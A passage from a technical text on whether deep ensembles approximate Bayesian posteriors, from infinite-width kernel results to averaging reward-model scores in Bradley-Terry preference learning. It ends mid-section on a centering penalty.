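A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two inputs. As the layers of a randomly initialized network get wider, the network's output approaches a draw from a Gaussian process with a kernel $K$ that depends on the architecture. In this limit, a random initialization is a draw from a prior over functions.

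Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out what gradient descent does to such a network. In the infinite-width limit, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of its output with respect to its weights. If the loss is squared error and training continues until the network fits every label, its prediction at a new input $x$ is

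$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big)$$

Here $X$ is the set of training inputs and $f_0$ is the random starting function. The neural tangent kernel, $\Theta$, measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another.

Like the second form of sample-then-optimize, the formula adds a correction to a random draw. The result is a posterior sample if the draw and the correction use the same kernel. When a developer trains only the last layer, the two kernels are equal ($\Theta = K$), so each trained network is an exact sample from the Gaussian-process posterior for noise-free labels. When the developer trains all layers, $\Theta$ differs from $K$. Lee and colleagues concluded that the trained networks are not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model in this case, unless the two kernels happen to be proportional.

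In an example with one training input, whose label is 2, and one new input, the random starting outputs have variance 1 at each input and covariance 0.5 between the two. $\Theta$ is 2 at each input and 1.2 between them. Training therefore changes the output at the new input by $1.2/2 = 0.6$ times the change at the training input.

| Distribution of predictions at the new input | Mean | Variance |
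|---|---|---|
| Posterior with prior kernel $K$ (members train only the last layer) | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary ensemble (members train all layers) | 1.2 | 0.76 |
| Posterior with prior kernel $\Theta$ | 1.2 | 1.28 |

The ordinary ensemble has the mean of one posterior and almost the variance of another. He and colleagues showed that, with noise-free labels, any infinitely wide deep ensemble has the posterior mean for prior kernel $\Theta$. Its variance is never larger than that posterior's, because training all the layers makes corrections with all of $\Theta$, while the random initialization supplies only the variance in $K$.

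He et al. supply the remaining covariance by adding to each member a fixed random function with covariance $\Theta - K$. Each trained member is then an exact posterior sample in the infinite-width limit, and the variance in the example rises to 1.28. The addition requires negligible extra computation.

They compared the methods on networks of ordinary size. With 20 training points and hidden layers 512 units wide, only their modified ensemble matched the variance of the exact posterior. An ensemble with anchored weights and noisy labels, but without the added function, had a similar mean but was overconfident away from the data. On flight delays, the modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones for flights like those in the training data, but better as conditions changed later in the year. When trained on handwritten digits and tested on a mix of digits and another kind of image,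 the modified ensembles made over 15% fewer errors among predictions with at least 60% confidence. A similar test on color photographs showed no clear difference.

Since the added function averages zero, it changes the spread and leaves the mean alone. To handle noisy labels, the mean needs a penalty toward the initial weights, as in the linear model. He and colleagues give the result as

$$\Theta(x,X)\big(\Theta(X,X) + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} y$$

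With noise variance 1, the mean in the example falls from 1.2 to 0.8.

These matches are exact only at infinite width. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) explains that in a network of finite width, the features change during training in a way that depends on the labels. For simple networks, this effect grows with the ratio of depth to width. Training only the last layer no longer gives the posterior either, because it keeps the features fixed, while a posterior over all the weights also updates the earlier layers. At finite width, gradient descent and exact Bayesian inference give different means as well as different spreads.

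The disagreement may be small in some networks. Lee and colleagues found excellent agreement between their linear approximation and several networks of practical size. But the approximation leaves out feature learning, which is a large part of why deep networks work well. We can't tell from the theory how large the error is for a fine-tuned language model. Measuring it would require a comparison with samples from that network's actual posterior.

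### Ensembles that fit every label

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) gives exact results for members of finite width by studying a simpler kind of model. A random-feature model computes $D$ random functions of the input, such as the outputs of an untrained hidden layer, and trains only the weights on those functions. If $D$ is larger than the number of training labels, $N$, the model is overparameterized and can fit every label exactly. Many sets of weights do so, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. All members of an ensemble are trained on the same data and differ only in their random features.

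Under mild conditions on the features, Dern and colleagues proved that the average of infinitely many such members equals a single infinitely wide model:

$$\bar h_\infty(x) = k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}y$$

The kernel $k$ is the average product of a random feature's values at two inputs. The right-hand side is also the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with prior kernel $k$ and noise-free labels. It does not depend on the members' width, so an infinite ensemble of narrow members makes the same predictions as an infinite ensemble of wide ones, as long as all members can fit the labels.

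When members have too few features to fit the labels, averaging them adds shrinkage, so their average behaves like a model with weight decay. This is a traditional reason for averaging, but it doesn't apply to overparameterized members, because averaging them adds no shrinkage beyond that of one very wide model. A small amount of explicit weight decay changes little, since the gap between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model grows at most in proportion to the penalty.

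The results hold approximately for finite ensembles and real networks. An ensemble of $M$ members with $D$ features each predicts about as well as one model with $MD$ features. Dern and colleagues trained three-layer networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices, and found that an ensemble did about as well as a single larger network with the same total number of parameters.

They then asked what the spread measures. Since the members average to the infinitely wide model, their variance at an input is the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that model's. In other words, it measures how much the prediction would change if the network were much wider. Whether it also measures uncertainty depends on the features. If the features are Gaussian, meaning that each feature's values at different inputs are jointly normal, the variance is

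$$\mathrm{Var}\big[h(x)\big] = v(x)\,\frac{\|\bar h_\infty\|_k^2}{D - N - 1}$$

where $v(x)$ is the Gaussian process's posterior variance at $x$, and $\|\bar h_\infty\|_k^2 = y^\top k(X,X)^{-1}y$ is the same for every $x$. An input with twice the posterior variance of another therefore has twice the ensemble variance, so the spread ranks inputs correctly.

The ensemble variance can still differ from the posterior variance in absolute size. With 6 training points and 200 features, the denominator of the ensemble variance is 193. With 400 features it is 393, so the ensemble variance falls by about half while the posterior variance stays the same. Doubling all the labels quadruples the ensemble variance and also leaves the posterior variance unchanged. Even in this favorable case, a developer would need to rescale the ensemble's spread before using it as a standard deviation.

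For non-Gaussian features, even the ranking can fail. Networks that use the common ReLU function $\max(0, z)$ have such features. When the input has only a few dimensions, a ReLU feature's values at the training inputs can determine its value at a new input, which violates a kind of independence that the formula above assumes. Dern and colleagues plotted the two variances for 6 training points and 200 ReLU features, and the curves had substantially different shapes across the range of inputs.

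Lee and colleagues also considered networks that train only the last layer, and found that the spread at infinite width equals the posterior variance. In Dern and colleagues' models, the spread vanishes at infinite width. The results differ because Lee and colleagues start the last layer at random weights, while Dern and colleagues start it at zero. Starting at zero leaves no prior draw for training to correct, so the random features are the only source of spread. The mean is the same with either initialization. A reward-model ensemble whose members all start with an output layer of zeros would also lose the spread that comes from random output weights.

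### From noisy labels to comparisons

A posterior mean for noise-free labels treats every label as exact. In the one-weight example, this mean is 2, while the posterior mean that allows for noise is 1. Human comparisons are very noisy, since labelers often disagree. A developer who trains reward models until they fit all the comparisons is therefore not computing the posterior-mean reward, even if the networks are wide enough for the theory to apply.

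Comparisons also break the linear result because their labels are choices between two responses. The exact results above all use squared error, which corresponds to a normal likelihood, but the Bradley-Terry likelihood is not normal. Without a penalty, training may have no solution to converge to. If every labeler picks the brief correct answer over the long wrong one, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, so a member's final gap depends on how long the developer trains it.

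A penalty makes the solution finite, but the solution is the posterior's most probable value, which equals its mean only if the posterior is symmetric. Let $w$ be the reward of the brief answer minus that of the long one, with prior $\mathcal{N}(0, 9)$, and suppose that one labeler picks the brief answer. The posterior density is proportional to $\sigma(w)\,e^{-w^2/18}$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and numerical calculation gives these values:

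| Estimate of the reward difference | Value |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, every member | 1.56 |
| Anchoring, average of infinitely many members | 1.87 |
| Posterior mean | 2.07 |

Under squared error, all three would be equal. Here the anchored ensemble is about 10% too low, and more members won't help.

It is also unclear how to perturb the labels, since one can't add normal noise to a choice. Osband et al. resample the data instead. He et al. treat class labels as numbers and fit them by squared error. Antorán et al. use a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centered on the posterior's most probable value. In this example, the mean of that distribution would be 1.56.

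As the number of comparisons that are informative about $w$ grows, the posterior becomes narrower and closer to normal, and the three estimates converge. They differ most for responses unlike any in the training comparisons, and a policy that optimizes the score can move toward those responses.

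## Judging how close ordinary ensembles come to the Bayesian average

The exact results for linear and very wide models do not show how an ensemble of ordinary trained networks behaves. Many researchers now describe such an ensemble as an approximation to the Bayesian average, but *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the method lacks the formal justification of traditional Bayesian approaches. Part of the disagreement is about what the word "Bayesian" should cover. For someone who wants to use the ensemble's mean as an expected reward, how far it is from the Bayesian average matters more than whether the method is called Bayesian.

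### Approximating an integral with a few networks

For a reward model with weights $w$, the posterior-mean reward is an integral over all settings of the weights:

$$m(x,y) = \int r_w(x,y)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Replacing the score $r_w$ with a predicted probability turns the same integral into the Bayesian model average. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that the aim is to estimate this integral accurately, and that drawing posterior samples is only one way to do so. If two weight settings fit the data well but compute nearly the same function, the second adds almost nothing to the estimate. Someone who can train only a few networks should therefore look for probable weight settings that compute different functions.

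A deep ensemble tends to find such networks because the training loss has many basins, and different random starts usually lead to different ones. A basin is a region of weights from which training descends to the same low point. Variational inference, the usual Bayesian alternative, fits a simple distribution to the posterior. This is nearly always a normal distribution around one low point, so its samples all come from one basin and make similar predictions. Wilson and Izmailov (2021) add in a later essay, *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, that practitioners can usually use only 10 to 100 networks in a space with millions of dimensions. With so few, they would not want exact posterior samples, since some might be redundant or improbable.

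Wilson and Izmailov tested the argument on a regression problem small enough for them to calculate the Bayesian answer almost exactly. The ensemble's predictions moved quickly toward that answer as it grew to 50 members. Extra samples from the variational method made almost no difference. In the gaps between clusters of training data, the ensemble's predictions had about the right spread, while the variational method was extremely overconfident.

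Wilson and Izmailov also answered Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' objection that an ensemble combines hypotheses instead of concentrating on one. They replied that this is true of methods that build a richer model out of their parts. The members of a deep ensemble are repeated fits of one architecture to the same data, so when the data determine one function, all the members converge on it, as the posterior does. This is correct, but it's weak evidence that the ensemble is close to the Bayesian average before that point, because a single network would converge on the same function too.

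### How different the members are

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) give evidence in *Deep Ensembles* that networks trained from different random starts learn different functions. They trained image classifiers and counted how often two networks chose different labels for the same test image. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed, while networks from different starts disagreed much more and had almost orthogonal weight vectors.

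Fort and colleagues then sampled weights around one trained network in four ways: along random directions, by randomly switching off units, and from two normal distributions fitted to weights from the end of the training run. All the sampled networks made predictions close to the original network's. Less accurate networks disagree more because they make more mistakes, so the comparison took accuracy into account. Networks trained from independent starts still gave a better combination of accuracy and disagreement, and their advantage grew with harder datasets and stronger networks.

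In these results, ensemble members differ from each other more than samples from simple single-basin approximations do, but the members may still differ less than posterior samples would, or in different ways.

Separate basins can also be less distinct than they look. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections moves a network to a distant point in weight space without changing its function. According to the permutation hypothesis, the solutions that wide networks reach from different starts would all lie in one basin if their units were put in matching order. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, therefore asked how well an ensemble can do when all its members are in one basin. They built such an ensemble by training one network for a while, copying it, and continuing to train each copy with the data in a different order.

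| Image dataset | Accuracy, five separate starts | Accuracy, five copies in one basin |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 62.9% | 59.8% |

When Lion and colleagues instead trained networks within one basin to imitate the members of a full deep ensemble, most of the gap closed. So a single basin contains much of the full ensemble's variety, which ordinary training within that basin doesn't find.

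The members of a reward-model ensemble often start from the same pretrained language model and differ only in a new output layer and the order of the data, which resembles copying a partly trained network. If the members all stay in one basin, the argument from multiple basins gives little reason to trust their average. This remains a conjecture for reward models because Lion and colleagues excluded pretrained networks from their experiments, on the grounds that a shared pretrained start would strongly affect the results.

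### Starting points instead of posterior mass

Even when members do reach different basins, an equal average may give each basin the wrong weight. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, worked out what happens as the number of members goes to infinity. They describe both methods as a search for a distribution $Q$ over weights that makes this quantity small:

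$$\int \ell(w)\, dQ(w) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

If $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood of all the data, $P$ is the prior and $\lambda = 1$, the solution is the posterior. Deep ensembles correspond to $\lambda = 0$. The formula then contains nothing to determine how $Q$ should divide its probability among equally good minima, so the starting points determine it. Wild and colleagues proved that if the loss has separate minima $w_1^*, w_2^*, \dots$, the share of members that end at each one approaches the probability $q_i$ that a random start falls in its basin. The mean score of an infinitely large ensemble is therefore

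$$\sum_i q_i\, r_{w_i^*}(x,y)$$

The posterior mean weights each basin by its posterior mass, which depends on how well the weights in the basin fit the data and how much volume they occupy. An ordinary ensemble weights each basin by the share of members that end up in it. Weight decay moves the minima, but that share still depends on the members' starting points.

Suppose a reward model's loss has two basins of equal depth. Networks in the first give the long wrong answer a reward of 0, and those in the second give it 2. The first basin contains three times as much posterior mass as the second, but training from a random start is equally likely to end in either. The posterior-mean reward is then 0.5, while the expected ensemble mean is 1.0, however many members the developer trains.

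In their essay, Wilson and Izmailov reply that equal weights are about right, since separate training runs reach very similar losses and the posterior has a similar shape around each solution. But the loss a developer sees is averaged over comparisons, while the posterior depends on the total loss. With 50,000 comparisons, average losses of 0.5000 and 0.5001 correspond to totals that differ by 5. If the basins around the two solutions have the same volume, the lower-loss basin has $e^5 \approx 148$ times the posterior mass of the other. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) also warns that modes may have very different posterior probabilities, and that runs from different starting points may converge to the same mode.

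Wild and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word". Wilson and Izmailov argue that variational inference and the Laplace approximation don't converge to the posterior either, however many samples one takes, yet people still call them Bayesian. This is a fair argument about labels, but an ensemble can be closer to the posterior than another approximation and still have a mean that is too inaccurate to use as an expected reward.

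### Making the members repel each other

Members of an ordinary ensemble train without any information about one another. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, point out that only random starts, the noise from training on small batches and the number of available minima keep them from ending up with the same function. They added a force that pushes members apart. In its ideal form, each member moves according to

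$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \nabla \log p(w \mid D) - \nabla \log \rho(w)$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the members themselves. The first term pulls a member toward more probable weights, and the second pushes it away from places where other members are crowded. The forces balance when $\rho$ equals the posterior.

In the one-weight example, the posterior is $\mathcal{N}(1, 0.5)$, and with ordinary weight decay every member ends at 1. If the members are instead normally distributed around 1 with variance $v$, the pull toward 1 on a member at $w$ has strength $|w-1|/0.5$, and the push away from 1 has strength $|w-1|/v$. The push is stronger when $v$ is below 0.5, so the members spread out until $v$ reaches 0.5, and they draw together to the same value when $v$ starts above it. The ensemble therefore settles at the posterior variance.

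In practice, one has to estimate $\rho$ from the members, for example by placing a smooth bump on each. This version reaches the posterior only as the number of members goes to infinity. It can also needlessly push apart two sets of weights that compute the same function, so D'Angelo and Fortuin built a second version that pushes the predictions apart instead.

On a small regression problem with two clusters of data, the version that pushes members' predictions apart came very close to the Bayesian answer. Ordinary ensembles were overconfident between the clusters, where Wilson and Izmailov had found them accurate. Toy problems evidently can't settle how close ordinary ensembles come to the Bayesian average, since the result depends on the problem and on how the networks are trained.

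Results on images were mixed. For classifiers trained on pictures of clothing, the best repulsive ensembles were slightly more accurate than ordinary ones and better at recognizing other kinds of images as unfamiliar. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate repulsive ensemble scored 85.9% and the ordinary one 85.6%, but the ordinary ensemble was the best of all there at detecting unfamiliar images when judged by the uncertainty of its averaged prediction.

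Wild and colleagues also compared ordinary ensembles with two variants that provably converge to a well-defined target. One adds random noise during training and converges to the posterior if the noise has the right size. The other adds both noise and repulsion between members. Across eight regression datasets, each of the three methods was best on two or three. To explain this, they ran 20 members on an artificial loss with 2,000 minima. Sixteen of the 20 ended up alone in a minimum, and all three methods left members in nearly the same places. Noise and repulsion make little difference when the members are already far apart and can't leave their basins.

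A guarantee about infinite ensembles is therefore of little practical value for ensembles this small. Ordinary ensembles may still be far from the posterior, but the better-justified variants may be just as far, since 20 networks can represent only a tiny fraction of the minima. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which uses deep ensembles to forecast El Niño, gives a reason for averaging that doesn't involve a posterior. Common losses for probability forecasts are convex, so the loss of the averaged forecast can't exceed the members' average loss.

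### Filling in the region around each member

An ensemble member represents its basin by a single point, while the posterior also covers the region around it. Wilson and Izmailov proposed covering that region by fitting a normal distribution to the weights each member passes through late in training, then averaging predictions over samples from all these distributions. On heavily blurred images, this method predicted much better than a plain ensemble.

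In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more widely, on images, movie reviews and molecules. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, formed ensembles of up to 20, and filled in the region around each network in three ways. This helped single networks and often helped small ensembles. But with 10 or more members, plain ensembles generally predicted better on data like the training data. The filled-in ensembles kept a small advantage at recognizing unfamiliar data.

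Performance stopped improving at about 200 samples, so the disadvantage did not come from drawing too few. In nearly every case that Jordahn and colleagues checked, shrinking the normal distributions toward the original points improved the predictions. They suggest that the local approximations may be too crude, that tuning each member separately may not suit the ensemble, or that the priors may be poor. Any of these could make an ensemble predict worse even though, in theory, it represents more of the posterior.

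Jordahn and colleagues also fitted the ensemble's weights to predict held-out images well, instead of setting them equal. The fitted weights came out almost exactly equal. This supports equal averaging for prediction, but it isn't evidence that the basins have equal posterior mass, because the fitting procedure didn't measure mass.

Researchers still combine deep ensembles with sampling. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) uses deep ensembles to capture the uncertainty between basins, then starts a sampler from each member to explore the basin around it.

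### A direct comparison with the posterior

The studies above mostly compare predictive performance, and a method can predict well while being far from the Bayesian average. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, measured the distance itself. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler whose output converges to the exact posterior if it runs long enough. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior density is high. To produce each sample, it does the following:

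1. Give the particle a push of random strength and direction.
2. Simulate its slide across the surface in many small steps, and compute the gradient on the whole dataset at each step.
3. Accept or reject the end point with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation. After a rejection, the particle stays where it was.

In the long run, the particle spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior mass. Steps 2 and 3 require a great deal of computation. Izmailov and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They ran three chains from different starting points, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Each sample took 70,248 simulation steps, and the whole run took more computation than 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

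They compared these 720 samples with an ensemble of 50 networks and several cheaper Bayesian methods. Agreement is the percentage of test images for which a method and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo average have the same most probable class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

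The Langevin samplers in the table resemble ordinary training with added noise. They use small batches of data and skip the correction in step 3, so they need less compute but are biased. The first row compares one Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain with the other two, which indicates how closely two good approximations agree.

| Method | Agreement | Total variation | Agreement, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted images |
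|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Langevin with momentum and cyclical step sizes | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Langevin with momentum | 92.0% | 0.109 | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| Langevin | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

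The ensemble is much closer to the posterior than a single network is, and clearly closer than variational inference, as Wilson and Izmailov had argued. It is about as close as the simplest Langevin sampler. In Izmailov and colleagues' figures, two of the Langevin samplers beat ensembles on total variation for clean images, although their text says the reverse. If we take 0.074 as the best achievable result, going from one network to 50 removes about 65% of the excess distance on clean images and 57% on corrupted ones.

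The ensemble still chooses a different class from the posterior average on 8.5% of clean images and 21% of corrupted ones, and it tends to be more confident. If one response has a 78.5% chance of beating another under the Bayesian average and a 90% chance under an ensemble, the total variation distance is 0.115. In the Bradley-Terry model, those probabilities correspond to reward differences of 1.3 and 2.2. With $\beta = 1$, the extra 0.9 multiplies an optimized policy's odds of giving the first response rather than the second by about 2.5. A reward model's errors may not be the same size as an image classifier's, but the example shows how much a moderate gap in probability can matter after optimization. Most reward-model ensembles also have far fewer than 50 members.

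The reference itself is uncertain. In a standard test, pooling the chains gave little more variation than a single chain for 91% of the predicted probabilities. For some individual weights, though, the chains were clearly sampling from different distributions. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule out that every chain missed a large region, and Jordahn and colleagues note that other researchers have since questioned whether the chains explored the whole posterior.

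Predictions from one chain were nearly as varied as those from all three combined, even though a chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated minima. The posterior therefore seems to have large connected regions with many different functions, which complicates the picture of separate basins that each hold roughly one function. A normal distribution around one solution may miss most of this variety, but a good sampler can find much of it from a single starting point.

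### Closer to the posterior, worse on corrupted images

On clean test images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more accurate than the ensemble, at 89.6% against 88.5%. When Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the images with noise, blur and other distortions, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's accuracy fell to 70.9%, while the ensemble's fell only to 77.0%. Under heavy corruption, even a single ordinary network was more accurate than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Similarly, the Langevin sampler closest to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was less accurate on corrupted images than the two simpler ones.

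A plausible cause is the difference seen in the two-weight example. When a feature is never active in the training data, its weight is random in posterior samples, while weight decay sets it to zero. If a corruption then activates the feature, it disturbs the predictions of every posterior sample but does not affect the ordinary network. The random weights follow from the prior, but the prior is a poor description of how such features behave.

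Closeness to the posterior and robustness to unfamiliar inputs are therefore different properties. In their essay, Wilson and Izmailov accept that a more faithful Bayesian average can generalize worse when the test data differ from the training data. So a reward-model ensemble's good performance on unfamiliar responses would not show that its mean is a posterior mean. A developer who computed the posterior mean exactly, under a standard prior on weights, might also get less accurate rewards on the unusual responses that optimization produces.

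### An exact posterior under a learned prior

All these comparisons assume a fixed prior. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues proved that a deep ensemble is an exact posterior if the data may choose the prior. Their starting point is empirical Bayes, the practice of selecting the prior under which the observed data are most probable. They consider a common objective for choosing a prior $\pi$ and an approximate posterior $q$ together:

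$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The proof rests on three facts:

1. The KL term is never negative and is zero when $\pi = q$. If the prior can be any distribution at all, the best choice is therefore to copy $q$.
2. This leaves the average log-likelihood, which is highest when $q$ puts all its probability on weights that maximize the likelihood.
3. All these weights have the same likelihood. Bayes' rule then multiplies every prior probability by the same number, and rescaling cancels it, so the posterior equals the prior.

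Suppose that each of $K$ members maximizes the likelihood and has a prior probability of $1/K$. This prior is optimal by the first two facts, and by the third it is also the posterior. The equally weighted average of the members is then an exact Bayesian average. Wild and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because they held the prior fixed, so the two results don't conflict.

Real training meets the conditions only roughly. Two members with nearly equal average losses can have very different likelihoods, and Bayes' rule would then weight them unequally. With the Bradley-Terry loss and no penalty on the network's weights, the likelihood may have no maximum.

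The more serious problem is that the prior gives zero probability to every reward function except the members that training happened to find. In the two-answer example, the learned prior gives "accuracy only" a probability of 100%. Even if a thousand later labelers all preferred the long answer, the posterior would not change unless the developer chose a new prior. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such priors are arguably too strong, because they make Bayesian inference trivial.

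The theorem also doesn't distinguish good ensembles from bad ones. Many priors are optimal in its sense, and it provides no way to choose among them. A single network that maximizes the likelihood qualifies, as do five identical copies of it, under a prior that puts all its probability on that network.

The protection against the optimizer's curse holds only if the true reward behaves like a draw from the prior. Under the learned prior, one of the members would have to be exactly the true reward function. If all five members overrate long wrong answers, the posterior puts all its probability on reward functions that give those answers high scores.

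## Putting reward scores on one scale before averaging

The experiments that compared ensembles with exact posteriors averaged predicted probabilities. People who optimize a policy against a reward-model ensemble usually average the scores used to compute those probabilities. Nobody observes these scores directly, and an ensemble's average score can be badly wrong even when its average probability is accurate.

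### Averaging scores and averaging probabilities

The margin between two responses is the score of one minus the score of the other. Suppose an ensemble has two members, whose margins for the brief correct answer over the long wrong one are +6 and −2. The mean margin is 2, which implies a probability of 0.88 that a labeler picks the brief answer. The mean of the members' own probabilities, 0.998 and 0.119, is 0.56.

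If the posterior consisted of these two members with equal weights, both averages would be correct. The Bayesian model average would be 0.56, the chance that the next labeler picks the brief answer, and the posterior-mean margin would be 2, the expected difference in reward.

Labels are a much better test of the mean probability than of the mean margin. If the first member's margin were 12 instead of 6, the mean probability would barely change, from 0.558 to 0.560, but the mean margin would rise from 2 to 5. With $\beta = 1$, optimization would then multiply the policy's odds of giving the brief answer by 148 instead of 7. Each time a labeler picks the brief answer, the log-likelihood of that label is only 0.0025 higher with a margin of 12 than with a margin of 6. The size of such a margin depends mostly on the weight penalty and the length of training.

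Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example with three responses. In the data, A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 98% of the time. Two reward models fit the second figure exactly but learn 99.99% and 98.01% for the first. They look almost equally good as predictors, but their margins for A over C are 9.2 and 3.9. For A against B, the first model implies a probability of 99.5% and the second 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first model, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

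So evidence that deep ensembles predict well, or come close to the Bayesian model average, does not apply directly to their mean reward. One member with large scores can also outweigh the rest. If four members score the long answer 1 point higher and a fifth scores the brief one 6 points higher, the brief answer's mean score is 0.4 higher, although its mean probability of winning is only 41%. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) warn in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the plain mean of members' scores will not stop a policy from exploiting one member's overestimate of a reward, even when the other members are accurate.

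Averaging margins, like averaging forecasts, can't give a loss above the members' average loss, because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the margin. But the mean margin can have a much higher loss than the mean probability. In the two-member example, if a labeler picks the long answer, the loss is 2.13 for the mean margin and 0.82 for the mean probability.

Averaging scores can work better than averaging probabilities for choosing a class. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), averaging logits, the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size, and averaging uncalibrated probabilities gave the lowest. But accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, while a KL-penalized policy also depends on how large the score differences are.

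A developer could work with probabilities throughout. The five members in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) output preference probabilities directly, without scoring each response. However, averaged probabilities may not correspond to any reward function. Suppose the two members also have margins of +6 and −2 for the long answer over a third response. The mean probability is then 56% both for the brief answer over the long one and for the long one over the third. A single reward function that matched those two probabilities would give the brief answer a 62% chance against the third response, but the members' mean is 51%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no reward function fits the probabilities exactly, the best-fitting one depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons.

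### What comparisons leave undetermined

Because the loss depends only on score differences, each member's scores can contain a different arbitrary constant for every prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that this makes the median or minimum of the members' scores meaningless. The constants also distort the spread of the scores. If one member scores two answers to a prompt 2 and 0 and another scores them 12 and 10, the members agree on the difference, but their standard deviation on each answer is 7.1.

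The scale of the scores comes from an assumption about noise in human choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one, in which the preference probability is $\sigma(\text{margin}/s)$. Here $s$ measures the noise, and the usual formula sets it to 1. Doubling the noise has the same effect on labels as halving every difference in reward, so a pair that people label correctly 90% of the time becomes one they label correctly 75% of the time, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains. A margin of 2 therefore means two units of labeler noise, and the difference in quality it represents depends on the size of that noise.

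The unit may also vary between comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the true difference in reward multiplied by the labeler's attention, plus a term for default tendencies. Labels alone can't separate these parts. If attention is the same everywhere, it only rescales the rewards. But in a visual task where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, their choices' sensitivity to the true difference varied sixfold between people.

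Unequal attention across comparisons can make a reward model rank responses in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Labelers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because B's advantage over C is easy to see. Most labelers prefer the better response in every pair, but the best Bradley-Terry fit still ranks B above A. Averaging more ensemble members won't correct this, because they all fit the same labels.

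*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) handles differences between labelers by estimating a noise scale together with the reward. This requires further assumptions, because multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same number doesn't change the predicted choices.

Whether these ambiguities matter depends on how the developer uses the mean score:

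| Change to the scores | Best-of-n on one prompt | KL-penalized training across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A constant for each prompt, which may differ between members | No effect | No effect on the best policy, but gradient estimates may be noisier |
| One positive factor for all members and prompts | No effect | Same as changing $\beta$ |
| A different factor for each member | Can change the winner | Can change which responses the policy favors |
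| A different factor for each prompt | No effect | Changes how far the policy moves on each prompt |

The constants in the first row add the same amount to every candidate's score, and in training the amount they add doesn't depend on the policy. The last row matters when labelers are noisier on some topics. Suppose two answers differ by 2 in true reward on both an arithmetic prompt and a legal one, but labelers are twice as noisy about law. The learned margins are then 2 for arithmetic and 1 for law. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7.4 on the arithmetic prompt and by only 2.7 on the legal one.

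All members of a deep ensemble are trained under the same noise assumption, so the convention $s = 1$ doesn't put their scores on different scales. If one member's scores vary much more than another's, the difference comes from training and may reflect how strongly each member distinguishes good responses from bad ones. Rescaling each member separately can remove that information.

### Removing the constants

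Eisenstein and colleagues add a centering penalty to each member's loss:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2\big]$$

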